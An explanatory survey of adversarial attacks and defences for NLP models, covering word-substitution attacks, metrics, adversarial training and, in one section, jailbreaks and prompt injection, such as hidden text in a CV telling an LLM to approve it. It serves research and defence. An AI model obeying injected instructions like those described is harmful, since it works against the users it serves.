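# Attacks and Defences in NLP Robustness Research: How the Two Streams Work, Interact and Can Be Classified Together

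## What robustness means for language models, and how research on it divides

Robustness in natural language processing (NLP) is the degree to which a model keeps giving correct outputs when its inputs differ from its training data. These differences can be accidental, such as typing errors or an unfamiliar dialect, or chosen by an attacker to make the model fail. Early work on attacks dealt mostly with classifiers, which sort texts into categories, but much of the recent work deals with large language models (LLMs), which are used in chatbots and software agents.

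A classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative gives this sentence a negative label: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." If "contrived situations" becomes "engineered circumstances" and "totally" becomes "fully", the same classifier labels the sentence positive, though no reader would take it for praise. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, made the altered version with TextFooler, a program that swaps words for near-synonyms until the label changes.

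### Adversarial examples

The altered sentence is an adversarial example. Write f for the classifier, x for the original text, y for its correct label and x′ for the altered text. Then x′ is an adversarial example if

f(x′) ≠ y and Sim(x, x′) ≥ ε

where Sim is a function that scores how alike two texts are, and ε is the lowest score the experimenter will accept. Jin and colleagues put f(x) where this version has y, so that the prediction has to change rather than be wrong. The two conditions agree whenever the model labels the original correctly, and attacks usually skip the texts it already gets wrong.

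Most of the difficulty lies in the second condition, which is meant to ensure that the altered text means the same as the original. Without it, an attacker could swap the sentence for a glowing review and claim a success. No function computes sameness of meaning exactly, so TextFooler approximates it by using a second neural network to turn each sentence into a vector and taking the cosine of the angle between the two vectors as the score. Because this is only an approximation, Jin and colleagues also had people label the original and altered texts. The labels agreed 92% of the time on film reviews, and 85% of the time on a task where the rater judges whether one sentence follows from another. Some of the remainder is presumably ordinary disagreement between raters, but some of it is real change of meaning. For example, a text reporting that a kid is running doesn't imply that a girl is running,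 so a model that changes its answer when "kid" is replaced with "girl" in the conclusion is right to do so.

*Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2022) surveys how researchers define and test robustness. It cites a check of several techniques for altering text, which found that a significant portion of the altered texts no longer fit their original label or that human raters disagreed about the label.

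Sim need not measure meaning. *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, part of the documentation for the open-source attack library TextAttack, distinguishes two kinds of similarity. Under visual similarity, x′ may differ from x by a few characters, as it would after a typing error, while under semantic similarity it may look quite different as long as it paraphrases x. With either kind, the result depends on how strictly the experimenter applies it. When Jin and colleagues removed the sentence-similarity check from their attack on BERT, a pre-trained language model, the model's accuracy on attacked film reviews fell from 11.5% to 6.2%.

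The perturbation set of x contains every text x′ that the attacker may use. A model is robust at x if f(x′) = y for every x′ in that set. An attacker therefore needs to find only one failure, while a defender has to rule out all of them. These sets are large: a 20-word sentence with five acceptable substitutes for each word has 6²⁰ versions, or about 3.7 quadrillion.

### Shifts in data without an attacker

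Wang and colleagues describe accidental and hostile changes with one scheme. A model f learns from pairs (x, y) drawn from a distribution D and is tested on pairs (x′, y′) drawn from a different distribution D′. Robust accuracy is the probability that f(x′) = y′ for a pair drawn from D′. Adversarial robustness is the case where someone builds D′ by altering inputs. In the natural case, D′ arises without such alteration, as with other speakers, other dialects, or a new collection of texts for the same task. Miller and colleagues, for example, built four new test sets for SQuAD, a question-answering benchmark, without picking questions to defeat the systems they tested, and most of those systems did not generalise to the new sets.

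Natural robustness is a model's average performance on texts that occur in practice, while adversarial robustness is its performance on the worst text in a set. Improving one does not necessarily improve the other. For image models, Taori and colleagues found in 2020 that robustness to synthetic changes might add little or no robustness to natural ones. Wang and colleagues considered the question underexplored for text. The two kinds of failure may still share a cause, because models often learn features that correlate with a label in the training data but do not determine it. A change of dataset or a deliberate attack can break that correlation.

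A robust model should also change its answer when the correct label changes, and some tests check this by making a small edit that changes the label.

### Threat models and access

A claim that a model is robust to attack is incomplete without a threat model, which is a description of what the attacker wants, knows and may change, and what resources they have.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classifies attacks by the attacker's goal. It distinguishes attacks on integrity, which make a system perform wrongly, from attacks on its availability to other users and on the privacy of its data or design. For generative models it adds a fourth goal, misuse, where the attacker wants to get round the owner's restrictions on outputs. The film-review attack targets integrity, and the attacker changes only the text at the moment of use. In other threat models, the attacker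 can tamper with training data, the model's weights, or documents that the model will retrieve.

An attacker's knowledge of the model is usually described as white-box, black-box or grey-box. A white-box attacker has the whole model, including its weights, and can compute gradients, which show how the output responds to a small change in each part of the input. Few real attackers have this much access, but according to NIST, it is still worth testing because it probes the system against the worst case. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs. A grey-box attacker has something in between, such as output scores but not weights.

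Researchers use "black-box" for attacks with different levels of access, which can mislead readers. Jin and colleagues call their setting black-box, although their attacker receives a confidence score with every prediction. NIST likewise uses the term for both score-based attacks and decision-based attacks, where the attacker sees only the final label. An attacker with scores can delete a word and judge its importance by how far the confidence drops, whereas one with only labels learns nothing from the deletion unless the label changes. It is clearer to classify score access as grey-box, and it helps to check what "black-box" meant in any older paper.

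The main resource this kind of attacker uses is queries to the model. Against BERT, TextFooler used an average of 166 queries for film-review sentences of about 20 words and 1,134 for full reviews of about 215 words. An operator who limited users to 50 queries would face a different threat from the one tested.

### Three measures

Suppose a test set holds 1,000 texts and the model labels 940 of them correctly. Its clean accuracy, the accuracy on unaltered texts, is 94%. The attack then runs on those 940, and afterwards the model still labels 190 correctly. Accuracy under attack counts these survivors against the whole test set, which gives 190/1,000, or 19%. Attack success rate counts the attacker's successes against the texts the attacker tried, which gives 750/940, or 79.8%. One equation links the three:

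accuracy under attack = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

The difference in denominators matters when comparing models. A weaker model might label only 700 texts correctly before the attack and 190 after it. Its accuracy under attack is the same 19%, but its attack success rate is 72.9%, which makes it look more robust than the first model only because it had fewer correct answers to lose.

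In the experiment by Jin and colleagues, BERT's accuracy on film reviews fell from 86.0% to 11.5% under attack, an attack success rate of 86.6%. These numbers don't measure the quality of the altered texts, and a high success rate achieved with garbled sentences is weaker evidence of vulnerability than a lower rate achieved with fluent ones. Accuracy under attack also tends to overstate a model's robustness, because a better search may find successful attacks that the first one missed.

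### Attack research and defence research

That last point largely explains why the field has two halves. *Robust Natural Language Processing* (Omar et al., 2022), a survey with its own detailed taxonomy, broadly divides the literature into work on developing new attacks and work on training models to resist them. In the notation above, attack research looks for better ways to find a failing x′ in the perturbation set, and defence research changes f so that the search fails. "Training" is slightly too narrow for the second half, since a defence may also correct inputs, screen outputs or restrict the system around the model.

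The division between attacks and defences describes aims better than it describes individual papers. Jin and colleagues wrote an attack paper, but they also retrained BERT on the adversarial examples they had generated. When they attacked the retrained model, its accuracy on film reviews was 18.7%, up from 11.5% before retraining. The gain was modest, but it shows that examples produced by an attack can also be used to build a defence.

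Both streams took their modern form in research on images, although some of the earliest attacks targeted text. NIST traces attacks on the linear classifiers in spam filters to 2004. The method that set off the later growth dates from 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues and Biggio and colleagues independently used gradients to compute small changes that made a model misclassify its input. An image is a grid of numbers, so an attacker can change every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the model's error. A cap on the size of the change, often 8/255 of the brightness range, keeps the image looking the same. Defenders could then train models on the altered images.

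Text allows neither step directly. Words are discrete, so a gradient does not point to a usable replacement for a word such as "contrived". TextAttack also observes that two texts are truly indistinguishable only if they are identical. Researchers who moved to text therefore needed other ways to search and other grounds for saying that the right answer had not changed. Among them were Jia and Liang, who in 2017 misled question-answering systems by adding a distracting sentence to a passage. The function Sim replaced the cap on pixel changes.

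### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

With a classifier, every input has a correct label, and the aim is to hold that label fixed under small changes. Developers of LLMs have a further aim, that certain outputs should never appear at all. A jailbreak is a user's input meant to make a model break its own content rules. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give it a formal shape. Start from a request p that the model ought to refuse. The attacker turns it into p′, the system L produces a response, and a judge J, which may be a person, a rule or another model, returns 1 if the response counts as a success for the attacker:

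J(L(p′), p) = 1

This condition does not include Sim, for reasons that Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. Researchers attacking image classifiers needed to bound the change to the picture, because replacing a cat with a dog also changes the right answer. A harmful output from an LLM is wrong whatever the input was, so there is no natural bound on p′. The attacker may even retrain the model's weights. This would be pointless against an image classifier, since anyone who can retrain one can simply make it inaccurate, but someone who wants forbidden information from an LLM doesn't need to keep the rest of the model intact.

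Rando and colleagues hold that the newer problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate. The new aim could be easier in one respect, since a rule against an output needs no judgement about which label fits which input, but they reply that the same knowledge can come out in many forms, including as answers to a series of harmless-looking questions. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) says more generally that a model should maintain its intended training objective when someone alters its input.

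A prompt injection consists of instructions hidden in outside data that divert a model from its user's task. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses an LLM to score CVs. One candidate's CV contains hidden text telling the model to approve it. The candidate can do this without access to the recruiter's system and without any mistake by the recruiter. The attack works because an LLM receives its instructions and its data as one run of text and predicts what comes next. Programmers can close a similar weakness in databases by sending commands and data separately, but LLMs have no such separation inside a prompt, so David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully mitigated. The defender often has to prevent an action, such as sending an email, rather than a piece of text.

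People mix up jailbreaking and prompt injection, as Willison (2024) complained. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) distinguishes them by the attacker's objective and position. A jailbreaker wants prohibited content and is typically the user, while a prompt injection attacker exploits the mixing of trusted and untrusted text. Some of the confusion comes from a wider usage, which NIST shares, where "direct prompt injection" includes a user overriding an application's built-in instructions. Under that usage, the recruiter's case is "indirect prompt injection", which is what "prompt injection" means here.

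Of the three measures, attack success rate is the easiest to apply to jailbreaks, but there it depends on the judge, the choice of requests and how the experimenter counts repeated attempts. An attack that works one time in ten has a success rate of 10% on single attempts, but 65% if the experimenter makes ten independent attempts at each request and counts the request as a success if any attempt works. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many published studies compare unlike quantities of this kind. Clean accuracy has no single replacement, but evaluations still need some measure of usefulness, because a model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero and is useless.

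## How attacks on text models are built

TextFooler is one of a family of attacks on classifiers that researchers built between about 2017 and 2021. These older attacks are still a good place to start because their parts are easy to examine separately, and newer attacks reuse most of those parts.

*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind the library of that name, splits an attack into four components. The goal function decides whether an attempt has succeeded, and usually also scores how close a failed attempt came. For a classifier, the goal may be any wrong label or one particular wrong label. For a translation system, it may be an output that shares no word with the original translation. The transformation produces altered versions of a text. The constraints reject versions that differ too much from the original, and the search method decides which of the remaining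 versions to try and in what order. The transformation and constraints together determine the perturbation set, within which the search looks for a failure.

Morris and colleagues sorted 16 published attacks this way and found that many shared parts. Eight used the same kind of greedy search, and six took substitute words from the same set of word vectors. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021), a later survey, adopted and extended the four components.

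### Greedy word substitution

TextFooler's goal is any wrong label. It starts by ranking the words of the text. For each word w in a text X with correct label Y, it deletes w and measures how far the model's confidence in Y drops:

I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without w)

If the deletion alone changes the label, the score also includes the rise in confidence for the new label. The program does not replace very common words such as "the" and "when", because replacing them tends to break the grammar.

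The program then works down the ranking. For each word, it lists up to 50 substitutes whose vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the word's vector. Ordinary word vectors often place antonyms close together, since "good" and "bad" occur in similar sentences, so Jin and colleagues used vectors that other researchers had adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. The program drops any candidate with a different part of speech. It puts each remaining candidate into the sentence, drops those that bring the sentence-similarity score below the limit, and queries the model with the rest. If any of these versions flips the label, the program keeps the one closest in meaning to the original and stops. Otherwise it keeps the swap that most lowers the model's confidence in the correct label and moves on to the next word.

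This procedure tests only a tiny fraction of the possible altered texts. A text with W words and T substitutes per word has (T + 1)^W − 1 altered versions (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020, *Searching for a Search Method*). For 44 words with 50 substitutes each, that is 51⁴⁴ − 1, or about 10⁷⁵. A greedy search that tries each word's substitutes once needs at most 44 × 50 = 2,200 queries, plus 44 for the ranking. The filters and early stopping reduce this further. On news items averaging 43 words, TextFooler used an average of 357 queries against BERT.

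A greedy search can miss pairs of swaps that work only in combination. It still does well, and Yoo and colleagues suspect that the problem is approximately submodular, meaning a swap adds less the more swaps the attacker has already made. In such problems, taking the best next step each time tends to come close to the best overall answer.

How much the ranking helps depends on whether the experiment fixes the share of words changed. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words but picked them at random, BERT's accuracy on attacked film reviews was 68.3%, compared with 11.5% when they used the ranking. Yoo and colleagues let a random-order attack continue until it had tried every word. In eight of nine comparisons on BERT, its success rate was within five percentage points of the rate for an attack that ranked words by deletion. The ranking therefore seems mainly to help the attack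 succeed with fewer changes.

*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren et al., 2019) proposed a more elaborate ranking, PWWS, which takes its synonyms from the WordNet dictionary. It scores each word by multiplying the drop in confidence when an unknown-word marker replaces it by the gain from its best substitute. To find the best substitutes, the attacker has to try every substitute for every word before making the first swap, which uses up many of the queries a ranking is supposed to save. In 8 of 15 experiments by Yoo and colleagues, PWWS needed more queries than a greedy search with no ranking.

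*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) instead changes the source of candidates. BERT was originally trained to predict hidden words from their context, so the attack uses one copy of BERT to suggest substitutes that would fool another. It leaves the original word visible, because if "cat" were hidden in "I like the cat", "dog" would fit just as well. On full film reviews, the attack used 454 queries on average and reduced BERT's accuracy to 11.4%, while TextFooler used 1,134 and reduced it to 13.6%.

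A substitute word that fits the context may not mean the same as the original. BERT does not separate synonyms from antonyms, so on sentiment tasks Li and colleagues had to filter out the antonyms with a dictionary. Constraints also vary considerably between similar attacks. In the TextAttack library's settings, BERT-Attack accepts a sentence similarity as low as 0.2, while BAE, which also takes its candidates from BERT, requires about 0.94.

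### HotFlip and the limits of gradients

An attacker who has the model's weights can estimate the effect of a swap without trying it. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, did this to a news classifier that reads text character by character. The model receives each character as a one-hot vector, which has one entry for every symbol in the alphabet, with a 1 for the symbol present and 0 everywhere else. Swapping symbol a for symbol b changes a's entry from 1 to 0 and b's entry from 0 to 1. Let J be the model's loss, which is higher the more wrong its output is, and let x_a and x_b be the two entries. To a first approximation, the swap changes the loss by

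ΔJ ≈ ∂J/∂x_b − ∂J/∂x_a

One run of the model and one backward pass give these derivatives for every symbol at every position, so the attacker can rank all single swaps at once. If the derivative at the end of the word "mood" is 0.2 for "d" and 1.5 for "P", the estimated rise in loss from writing "mooP" is the difference, 1.3. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that this change made a classifier label a story about Soweto as science and technology instead of world news, with 95% confidence in the new label.

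HotFlip combines several changes using a beam search, which keeps the best partly edited texts at each step (ten in these experiments) and computes new gradients for each. When it could change up to 10% of the characters, it made the classifier give a wrong answer with at least 90% confidence on more than 90% of the texts. The changes had little effect on human readers, whose median accuracy was 87.49% on clean texts and 85.71% on altered ones.

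Gradients are less useful for text than for images, partly because their first-order estimate of the change in loss is reliable only for tiny steps. Swapping symbols or words is a jump of fixed size, and the loss can curve a lot along the way. The attacker could treat the word vectors as the input and move each one slightly, but most points in that space do not correspond to any word. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, add that moving every vector to a nearby word still replaces every word in the sentence, which a reader will notice.

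The gradient also contains no information about meaning. In "this was a good movie", the swap with the highest estimated loss may well be "bad", and the model would be right to change its answer. When Ebrahimi and colleagues adapted HotFlip to whole words, they required each replacement to have the same part of speech as the original word and a cosine similarity to it above 0.8. Under these constraints, they found only 41 adversarial examples with one or two swaps, or 2% of the correctly classified test sentences.

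Even for ranking words, gradients had little advantage except speed. Yoo and colleagues found that ranking words by deleting them or replacing them with the unknown-word marker worked as well as ranking by gradient, or better, in 12 of 15 settings. Both of these methods need only the model's scores.

### Greedy, genetic and swarm search

A greedy search keeps every swap it makes. Alzantot and colleagues avoided this with a genetic algorithm, which maintains a population of 60 altered versions of the text. In each round, the algorithm scores every version by the model's confidence in the label the attacker wants, then picks pairs of versions as parents, favouring those with high scores. Each child takes every word at random from one of its two parents, and the algorithm then makes one more swap. The attack stops after 20 rounds if it has not succeeded. Against an LSTM, an older type of neural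 network, it succeeded on 97% of film reviews, compared with 52% for greedily repeating the single-swap step.

*Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) used particle swarm optimisation, which also works on 60 versions at once. The algorithm records the best form of each version so far and the best form in the whole swarm. In each round, it copies words from these two records into each version with some probability, relying more on the version's own record at first and more on the swarm's later. When all three methods used the same WordNet synonyms, the swarm fooled BERT on 80.9% of short film reviews, the genetic algorithm on 78.4% and a greedy search on 64.6%.

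Zang and colleagues did not test beam search, which turned out to be a strong competitor. Yoo and colleagues ran all of these methods on the same candidates under the same constraints. The table gives their results for BERT with WordNet synonyms. Query counts are averaged over successful attacks.

| Search method | Film-review sentences: success | Queries | Yelp customer reviews: success | Queries |
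|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, words ranked by deletion | 54.0% | 40 | 54.3% | 238 |
| Greedy, PWWS ranking | 58.2% | 71 | 58.2% | 395 |
| Greedy, no ranking | 59.4% | 69 | 63.2% | 1,480 |
| Beam search, eight texts kept | 65.8% | 303 | 67.3% | 9,674 |
| Genetic algorithm | 65.6% | 1,063 | 62.1% | 8,257 |
| Particle swarm | 65.4% | 2,078 | 74.9% | 28,971 |

On short texts, beam search matched both population methods with a fraction of the queries. On the longer Yelp reviews, the swarm gained about 20 percentage points over the deletion-ranked search but needed about 120 times as many queries. The number of queries grows in proportion to the length of the text for ranked greedy search and to its square for beam search, so Yoo and colleagues recommend ranked greedy search for long texts or when time is short. *Don't Search for a Search Method* (2021) argued in response that simple heuristics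 are enough. It also found no difference between two formulas for scoring candidates.

The source of substitute words mattered more than the search method. With the same unranked greedy search on Yelp reviews, the success rate was 39.5% when substitutes came from word vectors under a strict similarity limit, and 93.2% when they came from HowNet, a database that describes words by basic units of meaning. Zang and colleagues counted 11 to 14 substitutes per word from HowNet across datasets, and three or four from the other sources. For "pie", HowNet's list included "ham", "popcorn" and "chocolate". Swapping one for another probably won't change whether a film review is positive, but these words are not synonyms.

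### What different edits preserve

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) lists four things an attacker may want to preserve: the meaning, the grammar, the overlap in characters with the original, and the appearance of an unaltered text. Which of these matter depends on the situation. Someone trying to get a plagiarised essay past a checker needs correct grammar, but readers of a pirated PDF may know it has been altered and not care.

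Readers who can correct the misspellings can usually still understand a text after its characters have been edited, but the edits make it look careless. A model that builds its representation of a word from characters may represent a misspelled word as if it were a different one. When Ebrahimi and colleagues changed "local" to "loral", the closest words in the model's representation included "moral" and "coral". Zang and colleagues consider such attacks easy to defend against, and a spelling corrector is an obvious first defence.

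Word swaps can keep the grammar and look natural, but each one may change the meaning. Paraphrasing a whole sentence gives the attacker more freedom and can produce fluent text, but the result shares little wording with the original, and it is harder to check automatically that the meaning is the same. The distracting sentences that Jia and Liang added to reading passages partly avoid this problem, because the original passage stays intact and only the addition needs checking.

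An edit that preserves a text's meaning can still change its correct label. If the task is to tell modern English from Shakespeare's, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label.

### How many altered texts keep their meaning

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris and colleagues tested whether two published attacks preserved the meaning of texts as claimed. They ran TextFooler against BERT on three sets of reviews and the genetic attack against an LSTM on one, with 1,000 texts from each set. Human raters scored from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70, both below the required average of 4 ("agree"). In one of the worse cases, TextFooler changed a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

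The attacks also introduced grammatical errors into 38% of the altered texts. Judges shown a mixture of real and altered film-review sentences told them apart 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Morris and colleagues then built a stricter version of TextFooler with the same search method. Based on human ratings, they set the minimum cosine similarity at 0.9 between a word and its replacement and 0.98 between the original and altered sentences. They also added a grammar checker. (They report TextFooler's original minimum for words as 0.5, but Jin and colleagues' paper gives 0.7.) The table shows how these changes affected the attack on BERT.

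| Dataset | Meaning rating, original | Meaning rating, stricter | Success rate, original | Success rate, stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp customer reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Film-review sentences | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI sentence pairs | not rated | not rated | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI sentence pairs | not rated | not rated | 95.1% | 14.8% |

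The limit on word similarity caused most of the drop in success rate. Removing that limit alone raised the rate back to between 52.9% and 87.1%, while removing the grammar checker added less than two percentage points.

Jin and colleagues had reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than Alzantot and colleagues had for their genetic search. The experiment also showed that this advantage came from looser constraints rather than a better search. Under equal constraints, the genetic search succeeded slightly more often, at 12.0% against 10.6% with the strict limits, though it used over 160 times as many queries.

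The stricter success rates probably somewhat underestimate BERT's weakness to fair word swaps, because a limit of 0.98 must reject some substitutions that a reader would accept. Even under the stricter rules, replacing "film" with "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" flipped BERT's label. The experiment also did not test freer paraphrases, which might succeed more often while keeping the meaning. But most of the original attack's success depended on changes that the stricter rules would not allow.

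Average ratings don't show how many individual examples fail, and estimates of that share vary widely. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) gives one of the highest estimates. It concluded that 96% to 99% of the attacks it analysed did not preserve meaning. The paper studied four word-substitution attacks and combined human judgements of single swaps with a probability calculation. In such a calculation, the chance of preserving meaning falls quickly as the number of swaps grows. For example, if each swap had an independent 70% chance of keeping the meaning, a text with five swaps would keep it only 17% of the time.

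The benchmark *Adversarial GLUE* (2021) kept a generated text only if at least four of five annotators agreed on its label and the majority label matched the original. According to *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* (2024), around 90% of the generated texts either changed the meaning or left the annotators in disagreement.

Researchers who built attacks reported better results. In the user study by Alzantot and colleagues, 92.3% of answers matched the original sentiment, close to the 92% that Jin and colleagues found. Zang and colleagues checked three attacks on two models and found that between 65.5% and 74.5% of successful attacks kept the correct sentiment. Raters agreed with the official label on only 90.0% of the unaltered texts, so the attacks don't account for all of the shortfall.

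Some of this disagreement arises because raters answered different questions. Changing "pie" to "ham" changes a sentence's meaning but not its sentiment. Morris and colleagues suspect that people also call two sentences "similar" when they differ by only a few words, even if those words matter. To show that a sentiment classifier has made a mistake, an attack only needs to leave the correct label unchanged. Zang and colleagues' figures imply that about a quarter to a third of successful attacks failed this test, which is far below 99% but enough to distort a comparison between two attacks or two models. Calling the altered text a paraphrase requires the stricter test of meaning, which many published examples would fail.

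Looking natural is another separate requirement for adversarial text. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), 378 participants assessed over 3,000 texts, some original and some altered by nine attacks, and recognised 60.3% of the adversarial examples as computer-altered. Looking natural matters if a person will read the text before or after the model does, and much less if only a machine will.

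### The same loop against large language models

All the searches described here repeat four steps: propose altered texts, score them, select the most promising, and update the starting point for the next round. Attacks on LLMs follow the same loop. The proposals may come from gradients if the attacker has the weights, from random edits, or from a second language model that revises earlier attempts. The score may be the probability of an output the attacker wants, or a judge's rating of the model's response. As with classifiers, selection can be greedy or population-based. People who look for weaknesses by hand do much the same thing, using their own judgement as the score.

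The similarity constraint does not apply to jailbreaks, because the attacker has no correct label to preserve. Attackers may still prefer fluent text because it looks less suspicious, but an unreadable prompt that works also counts as a success. In a prompt injection, the attacker controls only some of the text that the model reads.

Without a similarity constraint, an attack's validity depends on the output rather than the input. Morris and colleagues cut success rates from over 80% to under 15% by changing which inputs they would accept. With a jailbreak, the choice of judge can have a similar effect, because a lenient judge may count vague or useless answers as successes. The size of the search also matters more without a similarity limit, because the attacker can continue until the query budget runs out. If the target has a known defence, the score can also include getting past it.

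## How models are trained to resist attacks

Most research on defending language-processing models uses adversarial training, according to *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022). This means altering a model's inputs or internal values to raise its loss, then training the model on the result. Nearly every such defence therefore includes an attack to make those alterations. The methods differ mainly in which attack they use and whether it runs once or repeatedly as the model changes.

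### Adding attacked texts to the training data

In offline augmentation, the defender trains a model, attacks it on each training text, and gives every altered text the label of its original. The defender then trains a new model on both the original and altered texts. Jin and colleagues retrained BERT this way on examples generated by TextFooler.

A label copied from the original text to the attacked version is right only if the attack has not changed which label is correct. Ivgi and Berant (2021), in *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training*, found that TextFooler had changed "compelling" to "unconvincing" in a favourable comment on a film. Training on this text with its old label teaches a model to associate "unconvincing" with positive sentiment.

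A defender can also use an attack's edits without its search. Morris and colleagues' library lets users reuse the components of an attack for data augmentation. The transformation and constraints are enough to produce random acceptable variants of a text without querying the model.

In most early studies, researchers tested the retrained model only against the attack that had supplied its training examples. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, called the resulting gains "hardly surprising" and tested other attacks too. Their method attacks 20% of the training texts before each pass through the data, so the altered texts keep up with the model to some extent. It then minimises

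L(x, y) + α L(x′, y)

where L is the loss, x the original text, x′ the altered one and α the weight on altered texts, which they set to 1. TextFooler would have been slow for this purpose, since it took 17,268 seconds to attack 1,000 film reviews. Yoo and Qi cut this to 5,988 seconds by ranking words with gradients and using a smaller network to check similarity. They built two versions of the attack, with substitutes from word vectors in one and from BERT in the other, and training on either version lowered the success rate of both. The two versions share a search method, though, so this is a fairly mild test of transfer.

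### Fixed and recomputed attacks

Offline augmentation uses examples that target the old model, and the new one may have different weaknesses. Ivgi and Berant compared this method with online augmentation, in which half of every training batch consists of new attacks on the current model. They used both TextFooler and their own search, BFF, which can return to an earlier version of the text when a series of swaps stops helping. The table gives accuracy under attack, and a text counts towards it only if both searches failed on that text with 2,000 queries each. BoolQ consists of yes/no questions about Wikipedia paragraphs.

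| Altered texts used in training | Film-review sentences | IMDB film reviews | BoolQ | Training time on IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5% | 41.2% | 50.0% | 1× |
| Eight random variants per text, made once | 83.3% | 60.9% | 61.3% | 8× |
| BFF attack, run once | 84.6% | 54.3% | 62.3% | 60× |
| Worst of 1,000 random variants, at every step | 84.9% | 68.5% | 66.0% | 249× |
| BFF attack, run at every step | 85.3% | 78.9% | 68.7% | 271× |

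On IMDB, running the same attack at every training step (online training) instead of once (offline training) raised accuracy under attack by almost 25 percentage points. Online training also did better against a genetic attack not used in training, with 81.9% accuracy compared with 64.1% for offline training.

Some of this gain may come from the number of different altered texts rather than from updating the attacks as the model changes. On IMDB, training on eight random variants per text, chosen without using the model, worked better than training on one targeted attack per text. The size of the perturbation set also seems to matter. The film-review sentences had an average of about 28 allowed versions each, compared with about 10⁶⁴ for an IMDB review. A few fixed examples therefore covered much of the set for a film-review sentence, and online training added less than one point.

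### The min-max objective

Online augmentation is an approximate way to solve a problem with two nested parts. Write θ for the model's weights and X for a text's embeddings, the vectors that represent its words inside the model. If δ is a change to those vectors, the problem is

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(X + δ), y) ]

The inner maximum is the attack, a search for the change δ, of length at most ε, that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts the weights to lower that worst loss, averaged over the training texts (E). Because δ changes vectors rather than words, the attacker can follow the gradient in small steps, as with images.

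The usual method for the inner problem is projected gradient descent (PGD), although for an attacker the steps go uphill. Each step is

δ_new = Π( δ + α g/‖g‖ )

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to δ, and α is now the length of the step. Π is the projection, which shortens δ to length ε if the step has made it longer.

For example, a toy classifier might represent a review by two numbers, X = (0.6, −0.2), and have the weights (3, 4). Its score is 3 × 0.6 + 4 × (−0.2) = 1, which the logistic function turns into 73.1% confidence that the review is positive. The review is positive, so the loss is minus the natural logarithm of that confidence, or 0.313. The loss rises fastest in the direction (−0.6, −0.8). With steps of length 0.1 and a limit ε of 0.15, the second step would bring the perturbation δ to length 0.2, so the projection shortens it to 0.15.

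| Point | δ | Score | Confidence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | 1.00 | 73.1% | 0.313 |
| After one step | (−0.06, −0.08) | 0.50 | 62.2% | 0.474 |
| After two steps and the projection | (−0.09, −0.12) | 0.25 | 56.2% | 0.576 |

After the inner problem, the training step holds δ fixed and moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss at the altered point. With a learning rate of 1, the weights become about (3.22, 3.86), and confidence at that point rises from 56.2% to 60.1%. The next step starts with another text and a new search. A real model has hundreds of numbers per word, and the direction of the gradient changes from step to step, but the procedure is the same.

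### What FreeLB changes

Finding δ in K steps takes K forward and backward runs through the network, while ordinary training takes one. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) noticed in *FreeLB* that much of this work was wasted. Each backward run that computes the gradient for δ can also give the gradient for the weights with almost no extra computation, but standard PGD training uses only the weight gradient at the final point. FreeLB averages the weight gradients from all K points and then updates the weights once. In the toy example, this would mean learning from all three rows of the table, although FreeLB starts from a small random δ instead of zero.

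Zhu and colleagues developed FreeLB, an adversarial training method, to improve performance on ordinary text, not to make models more secure. It raised BERT's overall score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4. Adversarial training of image models, by contrast, usually lowers their accuracy on unaltered images.

The altered vectors usually fall between those of real words, so they don't correspond to any text. Zhu and colleagues say this makes their attacker "strictly stronger" than one who edits text, because it can make changes that no edit could produce. That holds only for edits whose vectors lie within the distance ε. An attacker who edits text can still use a synonym whose vector is farther away.

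### Training over the synonyms of a word

Two methods fit the region to the words that an attacker might use. Both take a word and its synonyms and allow any weighted average of their vectors. For "film", with "movie" and "picture" as its synonyms, every allowed point has the form

w₁ v(film) + w₂ v(movie) + w₃ v(picture)

where v gives a word's vector and the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. This region is the convex hull of the three vectors, the smallest convex region that contains them all. The attack adjusts the weights by gradient steps, so it needs no projection to stay inside.

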